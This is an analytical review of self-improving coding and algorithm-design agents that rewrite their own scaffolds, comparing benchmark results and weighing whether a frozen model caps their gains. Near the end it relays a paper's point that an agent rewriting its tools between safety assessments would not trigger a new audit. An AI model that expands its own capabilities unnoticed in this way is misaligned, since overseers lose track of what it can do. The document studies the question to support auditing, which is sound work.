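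### Notes, logs and a progress tracker

The meta agents' changes to themselves mostly concern keeping records:

- One reads earlier test results and adds a summary to the meta agent's prompt.
- A tracker stores every score and compares the latest five with the five before.
- A memory file holds conclusions and plans for later iterations.
- Another change recommends bold edits when many iterations remain and cautious ones near the end.
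- A check warns when a task agent gives almost every paper the same verdict.

Any team that runs experiments already keeps a log and checks the latest results before making a change. It is interesting that nobody asked for these features, as the researchers stress, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was presumably trained on thousands of programs that contain them.

The memory file shows the value and the risk of such notes. In one run, it recorded that agent 66 had accepted 94% of papers and fallen to 52% accuracy, and the next edit tightened the criteria, which was a sensible response to a large error. The same file ranks agent 55, at 63%, above agent 64, at 61%, and includes a plan to combine their strengths. If those scores come from 100 papers each, the difference is well within the noise, so later edits can be based on chance differences.

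Comments in the code are again unreliable. According to its comment, the function that summarises results analyses recent evaluations, but as printed it takes the last ten files in whatever order the computer lists them, so they may not be recent.

The researchers credit memory and performance tracking for the successful transfer, based on reading the code. They did not test the features by removing them one at a time, so most of the effect may come from reading the test results and little from the memory.

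### Fifty iterations and two hundred

Gains per iteration shrank in the grading experiments, whereas they should hold steady or grow if improvements to the meta agent compound. Evolved hyperagents with fixed meta agents reached a median accuracy of 63.0% after 50 iterations. In separate runs, the same hyperagents could keep editing their meta agents, and they reached 64.0% after 200 iterations.

The head start also faded. Runs that began with the original hyperagent reached 61.0% after 200 iterations, and the 3-point difference isn't statistically significant. The evolved hyperagents reached that level sooner, but there is no sign that their lead was growing.

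The researchers take the higher median as a hint that improvements can accumulate across runs. They argue, fairly, that a point is harder to gain at 60% than at 0%, but ProofAutoGrader reached 67.0%, so there was still some room to improve. In an appendix, they acknowledge that improvement levels off within a few hundred iterations and suggest that the fixed tasks and scoring may be the cause.

### Agents that choose the parents

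In the side experiment, the newest agent could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which began as a random draw. All five runs soon arrived at versions of *upper confidence bound* selection, a textbook method that adds a bonus to the scores of little-tried options. With *N* children in the whole archive and *n* of them belonging to one agent, the bonus was a constant times

√( ln(N + 1) / (n + 1) ).

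With 20 children in the archive, this comes to 1.74 for an agent with no children and 0.78 for one with four.

The median score, averaged over paper review and robot design, was 0.428 with randomly chosen parents, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with the hand-written rule. None of these differences is statistically significant. Random choice achieved about 80% of the hand-written rule's gain.

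### A second case: designing optimisation algorithms

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to optimisation algorithms, which search for the lowest value of a mathematical function. A task agent edits the algorithm, and a hyper agent edits both the task agent's instructions and its own. Both agents run on DeepSeek-V4-Pro for 100 steps, and the model's weights don't change.

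The score is the share of the possible improvement that the algorithm achieves. For example, an algorithm that lowers a value from 100 to 5, when the lowest possible value is 0, scores 0.95. In the run that Yu and colleagues describe in detail, the score rose from 0.877 to 0.920 at step 4. They mention no higher score until step 63, when it jumped to 0.971. Just before that jump, the hyper agent had given itself an instruction to check earlier edits for truly new designs, and had suggested that the task agent combine different search methods. A best-so-far curve can apparently rise again after staying flat for more than 50 steps.

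In the final test, the evolved algorithm scored 0.967, compared with 0.894 for the best existing one. Yu and colleagues call this a 121.7% improvement, but that figure compares how far each score is above the weakest competitor's. The test functions also guided the search, so they weren't truly held out. Yu and colleagues do report good results on other problems, including route planning for drones.

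The hyper agent's first prompt contains a good deal of advice, although the title describes evolution "from zero". According to the prompt, task agents in previous experiments made only small parameter changes, which "caused scores to plateau for 20+ generations". The prompt then gives an instruction to make the task agent try different algorithms and names several, including SHADE. The improvement at step 4 came from a variant of SHADE.

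## Whether the frozen model sets the ceiling

The table lists the main runs of agents that write or rewrite scaffolds. Live-SWE-agent is missing because it starts over on each task and so has no rounds to compare. A dash means the timing is available only from a chart or not at all.

| Run | Model doing the tasks | Iterations | Start | End | When most of the gain came | Held-out check | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
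| Self-Taught Optimizer, parity | GPT-4 | 3 | 61% | on a chart only | – | 50 new puzzles | 5 |
| Meta Agent Search, mathematics | GPT-3.5 | 30 | 39.0% (best hand-made agent) | 53.4% | – | 800 questions | 1 |
| Gödel Agent, mathematics | GPT-3.5 | up to 30 | 28.0% | 64.2% | – | 800 questions | 6 |
| SICA, SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini | 15 | 17% | 53% | Jumps at iterations 4 and 9 | None | 1 |
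| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80 | 20.0% | 50.0% | Two-thirds by agent 24 | Polyglot, up 14.7 points | 1 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, Polyglot | o3-mini | 80 | 14.2% | 30.7% | – | Up about 14 points on unseen tasks | 3 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, SWE-bench | GPT-5-mini | 8,000 task attempts | 53.2% | 61.4% | – | Up 5.3 points on 207 tasks | 1 |
| Group-Evolving Agents, SWE-bench | Claude Haiku 4.5, then Sonnet 4.5 | 30 | 20.0% | 71.0% | Middle and late, around the change of model | None on SWE-bench | 1 |
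| Mendel Gödel Machine, Polyglot | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 24 edits | 51% | 93% | – | About 93% on unseen tasks | few |
| ELITE from a weak agent, SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10 | 60.0% | 86.7% | First accepted update | Search used no benchmark tasks | 3 |
| ELITE from mini-SWE-agent, SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 or more | 71.7% | 83.3% | Spread over six updates | Search used no benchmark tasks | 1 |
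| DGM-Hyperagents, grading | o4-mini | 200 | 0% | 61.0% | – | 100 tasks | 5 |
| Hyper Algorithm Design Agent | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 0.877 | 0.971 | Jumps at steps 4 and 63 | Other problems only | 1 |

In SICA, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) on SWE-bench and ELITE's run from a weak agent, more than half of the gain came in the first third of the run. A ceiling set by the model would produce that shape. A poor starting scaffold would too, because the search would have a few large faults to repair and little to improve afterwards. Running the same model in human-built scaffolds can help separate the two explanations.

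### Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet with simple tools

Anthropic reported that the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic's scaffold had a prompt, a shell and a file editor, and the model worked on each task until it stopped on its own or filled its 200,000-token context. The DGM's base agent also gave the same model a shell and a file editor, but it scored 20%.

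Much of that 29-point difference probably comes from details of the tools. Anthropic's engineers tried several ways of editing files and found text replacement the most reliable. The DGM's base agent lacked it. The engineers also made the editor require full file paths, because models sometimes got relative paths wrong after leaving the starting directory. They looked for ways a model could misread each tool's description and rewrote the descriptions to prevent them.

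The DGM's best agent reached 50.0%, but only on 200 tasks from three projects. OpenHands, the hand-built agent, allows a rough comparison between the two sets, because with this model it solved 53.0% of the full benchmark and 51.0% of the DGM's tasks. If Anthropic's agent lost the same 2 points, it would score about 47% on the DGM's tasks. The evolved agent, which makes three attempts at each task, would then lead by six tasks, less than one standard error.

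Sources report different scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's launch post, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, shows the result as a bar chart, and Anthropic's *The best AI for developers* gives 70.3% without describing the method. According to Papernotes' *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet*, the model scored 70.3% with parallel attempts and a ranking step and 63.7% without them, both on a subset of 489 tasks. Towards AI gives the lower score as 62.3%. The two lower figures are probably the same result, since 63.7% of 489 and 62.3% of 500 are both about 311 solved tasks.

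| Scaffold | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM's base agent | 20.0% | 19.0% | 200 |
| Anthropic's set-up, one attempt | 49% | 63.7% | 500 and 489 |
| DGM's best agent | 50.0% | 59.5% | 200 |
| OpenHands | 53.0% | – | 500 |
| Anthropic's set-up, parallel attempts | – | 70.3% | 489 |

With the newer model, the evolved agent scored about 4 points less than Anthropic's set-up did in one attempt. The different tasks could account for that. Against Anthropic's parallel attempts, the more similar method, it was 11 points behind. (Nobody reran the search for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a new run might have closed some of this gap.)

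"Simple" is also a less exact description of Anthropic's set-up for the newer model. Augment Code's *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1* mentions that the set-up included a "planning" tool, which Anthropic had not published. Augment Code copied the rest of the design, added OpenAI's o1 to combine candidate solutions, and scored 65.4%. Trae, another coding tool, scored 70.6% with a searchable map of the code and a tool for step-by-step reasoning, but its system also used patches from other models. Neither result isolates the scaffold's effect on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score.

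In the table, replacing the DGM's base agent with Anthropic's set-up added 29 points for one model and 45 for the other. Going from there to OpenHands or to parallel attempts added only 4 and 7. The DGM's search brought its agent roughly to the level of Anthropic's set-up, but little further.

The improvement may have stopped short of the model's limit, though. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that closed commercial agents scored higher on SWE-bench than theirs. *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024) records that OpenHands stood third and Anthropic's own entry ninth on the public leaderboard of December 2024. Amazon and devlo, which had the top two entries, did not disclose how their agents worked, so those scores can't show how far a scaffold could take this model.

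### Has the gap narrowed with newer models?

A few developers have removed tools from their agents with little or no loss in performance. Vibe Kanban got its best result with Claude 4 Sonnet, 71% in at most 70 steps per task, after it dropped its custom tools and kept only a shell and a text-replacement editor, both of which Anthropic had trained the model to use. Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* says that cutting its agent to four basic tools hardly changed its score with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both companies develop coding agents, but they have no obvious commercial reason to report that their own extra tools were unnecessary.

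A larger scaffold doesn't seem to help much either. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 72% on the leaderboard *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, which uses the small task set that the DGM's was based on. With the same model, the hundred-line mini-SWE-agent solved 70.6% of the full benchmark. SWE-agent cost about $9 per task, going by the leaderboard's figure and before any discount for cached text, compared with 56 cents for mini-SWE-agent.

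These results suggest that elaborate scaffolds add little on SWE-bench Verified. They don't show that the gap between elaborate and minimal scaffolds has narrowed, because it was only 4 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But since 2024, researchers have stopped using scaffolds as poor as the DGM's starting one as minimal baselines. An agent with only a shell now outperforms the DGM's base agent, which had a shell and an editor.

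The benchmark also narrows the spread of scores, because its flawed tasks limit an agent that has memorised nothing to about 84%. *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues*, Keenable's compilation of Anthropic's reported scores, shows the last five results rising only 8.7 points over nine months, from 72.7% to 81.4%, with a final step of half a point. When all models and scaffolds approach the same limit, the differences among scaffolds must shrink, whether or not the models have become less dependent on them.

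SWE-Bench Pro leaves more room for improvement, and the gap there is still substantial. Across five 2026 models, the hand-designed SWE-Doctor beat mini-SWE-agent by about 9 points on average, while Live-SWE-agent's self-made tools added only 1 point.

Few searches use current frontier models. In the table of runs, only ELITE with Claude Opus 5.5 combines such a model with a good starting scaffold, and it gained 11.6 points in one run on 60 tasks. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) mentions another case, in which Xue and Yang let a model design its own improvement process as it ran. This beat two fixed improvement methods with a strong model but lost to them with a medium one.

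Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues read that result as a sign that scaffold changes help only as far as the frozen model allows. A simpler explanation is that the medium model had to invent the improvement process as well as do the tasks, and may have been bad at inventing it. GPT-3.5 had the same trouble in the Self-Taught Optimizer.

### Evidence for a ceiling

Four groups built scaffolds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in quite different ways. Anthropic wrote a short one that scored 49%, and the OpenHands developers wrote a longer one that scored 53%. SICA and the DGM both searched from weak agents, with different rules for choosing parents, and reached 53% and 50%. If a better scaffold could easily have taken this model to 65%, one of the four groups would probably have found one.

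Changing the model, by contrast, changes scores substantially with no work on the scaffold. Anthropic tested several of its models in the scaffold that produced the 49%, and Papernotes gives 33.4% for the previous version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the update raised the score by nearly 16 points. The DGM's best agent gained another 9.5 points when Zhang and colleagues ran it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

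Two earlier results are also consistent with the frozen model setting the ceiling. Scaffolds added little on the science questions of GPQA, and three search methods using DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached similar final scores on SWE-Bench Pro.

However, the four scaffolds' scores agree less closely than they seem to. SICA's 53% is a noisy score on 50 tasks, and SICA used o3-mini for part of the work. The designs are also similar, since all four ended with a shell and some way of changing part of a file. Human engineers had already settled on those tools, and the models that proposed them in the searches were trained on the engineers' code. Four searches that all try the obvious designs could reach similar scores well below the model's limit.

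### Evidence against

A score from one attempt is a poor estimate of what a model can do. Suppose a model always solves 40 of 100 tasks, has a one-in-five chance of solving each of another 30, and never solves the remaining 30. Its expected score is 46% with one attempt. With a perfect way of recognising a correct patch, the expected score rises to about 60% with five attempts and 70% with unlimited attempts. A scaffold that only makes the model more reliable can therefore raise the score by up to 24 points without giving the model any new ability.

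Real models can solve problems that a single agent or attempt misses. In El and colleagues' mathematics searches, GPT-3.5 solved far more questions with at least one of 90 agents than with the best single agent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 63.7% to 70.3% when Anthropic added more attempts and a ranking step without changing the model's weights.

Verdent's comparison hints that scaffolds may usually differ more in how often they succeed than in which tasks they can solve at all. On 100 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Verdent's agent solved 80 in one attempt and Anthropic's Claude Code solved 76. When success in any of three attempts counted, the scores were 86 and 85. With the model's thinking mode on, they were 82 and 78 for one attempt, and 88 and 86 for three. The samples are too small to establish a difference between the two products.

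Some searches also stalled below a level the model was known to reach. On reasoning tests, SICA, which uses o3-mini as one of its models, scored lower than o3-mini does without a scaffold. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ELITE improved on held-out tasks where the DGM and the Huxley-Gödel Machine stayed flat. Those plateaus were below the model's ceiling, so something in the search caused them.

Nor does a flat stretch always last, as the late jump in the Hyper Algorithm Design Agent's run shows.

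The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to. A model can limit what a scaffold achieves in one attempt on a limited budget, which is what most benchmark scores measure, and still be capable of much more with a better method of sampling and checking. The searches have been much better at repairing bad tools than at finding such methods. The DGM's last two edits tried to improve sampling and checking, but the resulting agent still failed half of its tasks.

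### A stock of ten edits

A curve can also flatten because useful edits are hard to find. Suppose that ten edits would improve an agent, and that the search finds each missing one with a probability of 3% per round. After *n* rounds it will have found, on average,

10 × (1 − 0.97ⁿ)

of them. That comes to 4.6 after 20 rounds, 7.0 after 40 and 9.1 after 80. The first 20 rounds bring in more edits than the last 40 do after the halfway mark.

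If each edit adds 3 points to an agent that starts at 20%, the expected score is 34% after 20 rounds, 41% after 40 and 47% after 80. This looks much like a published improvement curve. The calculation doesn't use the model's limit, so the curve would be the same whether that limit was 55% or 95%.

Waiting for a plateau doesn't help much, either. When one edit is left, a researcher who stops after 20 flat rounds will miss it 54% of the time. An editor twice as good, with a 6% chance per edit, would find 9.2 edits in 40 rounds instead of 80, but it still couldn't find more than ten.

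The stock of edits can grow beyond ten because one edit can make another possible. SICA could refine its symbol locator only after it had built one. The next table extends the example by letting each discovery add new edits to the stock.

| New edits opened by each discovery | Found after 20 rounds | After 40 | After 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6 | 7.0 | 9.1 |
| 0.5 | 5.2 | 9.1 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 12.0 | 24.0 |
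| 1.5 | 6.9 | 16.3 | 45.8 |

If each discovery adds half a new edit on average, the curve still flattens, but at a total of 20 edits instead of ten. If each adds exactly one, the curve rises in a straight line, and above one it accelerates. After 20 rounds, the accelerating search is only 2.4 edits ahead of the one with a fixed stock, a gap that a noisy test on 60 tasks could easily hide. Runs of 15 to 30 iterations are therefore too short to tell these cases apart.

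The longer runs look more like the upper rows. Rong He found that the average effect of an edit in the DGM's run fell with each generation, and evolved hyperagents gained about 1 point between iterations 50 and 200. But the example gives every edit equal value, whereas real searches may find the more valuable ones first, which would flatten the score even if the number of available edits were growing.

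### The stationarity argument

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* turns this distinction into a general argument about any loop that repeatedly revises something, whether a patch or an agent. (A checkpoint is a saved set of model weights.) The paper's three authors, who work at the company OnCorps, call the distinction a "stationarity dichotomy".

They begin with a quality score that has a maximum of 1. If round *t* adds at least η_t to the expected score, and the score starts at V₀, then the gains over *T* rounds satisfy

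η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T ≤ 1 − V₀.

An agent that starts at 50% can gain at most 50 points, so its gains must eventually shrink towards zero, though a late gain can still be larger than the one before it. The same reasoning applies to any percentage score, so we can't infer anything about the agent from a curve that flattens just below 100%.

Explaining a curve that flattens at 50% requires a further assumption. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume that the agent can reach only a fixed set of edits. If the best result within that set has quality *B*, then *B* replaces 1 in the inequality and the gains run out sooner. The stock of ten edits is an example of such a set.

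To avoid diminishing returns permanently, an agent would have to gain more than some fixed amount *c* every round. Its score after *T* rounds would then be at least V₀ + cT, which eventually exceeds any maximum. On a benchmark scored in percent, an agent that started at 50% and gained 1 point per round would have to exceed 100% after 51 rounds, which is impossible. Endless improvement of this kind needs a score without a maximum, such as the number of transactions a program handles per second. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that their proof depends on the maximum. On a percentage scale, a growing set of edits can only raise the level at which the curve flattens.

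The next premise is that rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the set while the weights stay the same. In their example, an agent faces a flaky test, one that passes or fails at random, and writes a small script to isolate it. The agent can then check patches it couldn't check before, and so reach fixes it couldn't reach in the first round.

This is plausible, and the scaffolds in this field contain many such tools. But it is often hard to say whether a tool lets an agent do new things or only makes it faster. For example, the DGM's base agent could change single lines through the shell before it gained an editor for doing so. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues admit that they have no principled way to distinguish ordinary reasoning from an action that enlarges the set.

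Their last premise is that the weights impose a ceiling, V*(W), the best quality that any scaffold the model can build could reach. From this they conclude that a system with a frozen model must eventually level off, though its set of reachable edits may first grow for a while and its gains may speed up. The set must grow for the system to escape diminishing returns at a given level, but growth isn't sufficient, since gains can shrink even as the set grows.

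The argument assumes that a frozen model sets the ceiling in principle, so it can't settle whether the model does so in practice. It also gives no value for V*(W), which might be very high. Gödel Agent solved the Game of 24 perfectly by writing a search program that never called the model, so the limit there was the model's programming ability rather than its skill at the game. The premise doesn't cover a scaffold that is allowed to retrain the model. A proof checker confirmed the algebra, but as Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues stress, it can't confirm the assumptions. Nobody has measured either of the two assumptions about scaffolds and weights.

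The title's advice follows if scaffold changes can matter as much as Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suppose. AI companies already test their models in good scaffolds, but they mostly start a new assessment after an event in training, such as a finished training run. An agent that rewrites its tools between two assessments would not trigger one. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues therefore want auditors to track whether the scaffold is expanding itself. Their advice requires only that the height of the ceiling be uncertain.

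### Thirty agents that fail together

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also ran mini-SWE-agent on 55 tasks from SWE-bench Lite. They used two models, Claude Sonnet and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and three kinds of feedback between rounds: none, the previous patch, or the previous patch with a list of tests that still failed. Each of the six combinations had five runs per task, which makes 30 agents, and each run had up to four rounds.

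Most of the value came from the first attempt. Over the later rounds, the average gain in the share of tests passed fell from 9.7 points to 3.6 and then 3.3 with Haiku, and from 15.6 to 6.8 and then 2.9 with Sonnet. This matches the predicted decline, but the gains could also have shrunk simply because fewer and harder tasks remained in each round. The loop stopped working on a task after its first success, and the average still includes those solved tasks, which can't improve further.

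The choice of model made a large difference. Haiku passed every test on 29% to 38% of tasks, and Sonnet on 71% to 75%. The kind of feedback had no detectable effect, though the experiment had only an 11% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed. Before the experiment, the researchers ran their scoring program on 50 patches known to be correct, and it rejected 23. They repaired the program and replaced some tasks, but the final set has no tasks from Django or SymPy, the two largest projects in SWE-bench Lite.

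The researchers then asked whether the 30 agents could do better by voting. On 23 of the 55 tasks (42%), at least half of the agents failed, so a vote would fail too. On some tasks, all 30 failed. The researchers conclude that repeated samples from one family of models share that family's blind spots.

The 42% reflects Haiku's weakness more than shared blind spots. Half of the agents ran on Haiku, the weaker model, and a tie counts as a failed vote, so the vote would fail on a task that all 15 Sonnet agents solved and all 15 Haiku agents failed. The vote's error rate was 6 points higher than the average agent's, but the interval for that difference includes zero, and the difference vanishes when only agents with the same model vote. The test included no agents from other companies, so it can't show whether a more varied group would do better.

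According to a related proof, picking the best answer from several agents reaches the best single agent's ceiling and never exceeds it, where "ceiling" means the highest quality an agent reaches on any task. This result doesn't carry over to benchmark scores, which are averages over tasks. If one agent solves only the first half of a benchmark and another solves only the second half, each scores 50%, but a program that can recognise the correct patches would score 100% by choosing between them. Selection among attempts is thus one way a scaffold can raise a frozen model's score, as the mathematics searches with GPT-3.5 suggest.

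### What 401 work sessions can show

For the other test, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues collected 1,211 commits (saved sets of changes) that programmers at a software company had made with AI help, and grouped those less than four hours apart into 401 sessions. In 70% of the sessions with more than one commit, the number of lines added and deleted per commit fell as the session went on. On average, each commit changed about 77% as many lines as the one before.

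Programmers showed the same pattern before AI tools, when the figure was 86% across 9,395 sessions. People tend to make the large changes first and polish afterwards, so edits can shrink even when nothing limits what they could achieve. Smaller edits also don't necessarily mean smaller improvements, because a two-line fix at the end may matter more than the 500 lines before it. About half of the AI sessions had only one commit, so they had no trend to measure.

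If the frozen model sets the ceiling, sessions with a stronger model might keep more of the code they write. Net lines were about 55% of all lines changed, whether sessions used Claude Opus or Claude Sonnet. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because developers chose the models themselves and often used Opus for planning.

Neither data set includes an agent that rewrites its own scaffold over several rounds. The benchmark agents revised patches with fixed tools, and the work sessions covered changes to a company's products. Both data sets show that revision tends to taper off, as the argument and most other accounts of editing predict.

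### An experiment that could decide it

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues described the missing experiment but did not run it. It would test one model with four increasingly capable scaffolds. The first has no tools, the second can run tests, the third can also search the code, and the fourth can write tools during a run and keep them for later rounds. Every scaffold would attempt the same tasks in every round, including tasks it had already solved, which would remove the main flaws of the benchmark test.

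For each scaffold, the researchers would record the gain per round and the *coverage*, the share of tasks that at least one of *k* attempts solves. They use coverage as a stand-in for the set of reachable solutions. In the earlier example of 100 tasks, a scaffold that only made the model more reliable would raise the score for one attempt but leave coverage at 70% for large *k*. A tool that let the model solve ten of the impossible tasks would raise coverage to 80%.

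The hypothesis predicts that coverage levels off for each fixed scaffold, and at a higher level when the scaffold extends what the model can do. Only the agent that writes and keeps its own tools could have a plateau that rises during a run. If coverage were the same with every scaffold, these tools would not have extended what the model can do at all.

The top rung matters most for self-rewriting agents, because people choose the tools on the lower rungs. Improvement from the second rung to the third would show that code search helps a frozen model, but not that an agent can discover such a tool. A smaller first test could use the published archives. Rerunning a few agents from one lineage ten times each on the same unseen tasks would show whether their edits made new tasks solvable or made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already solve.
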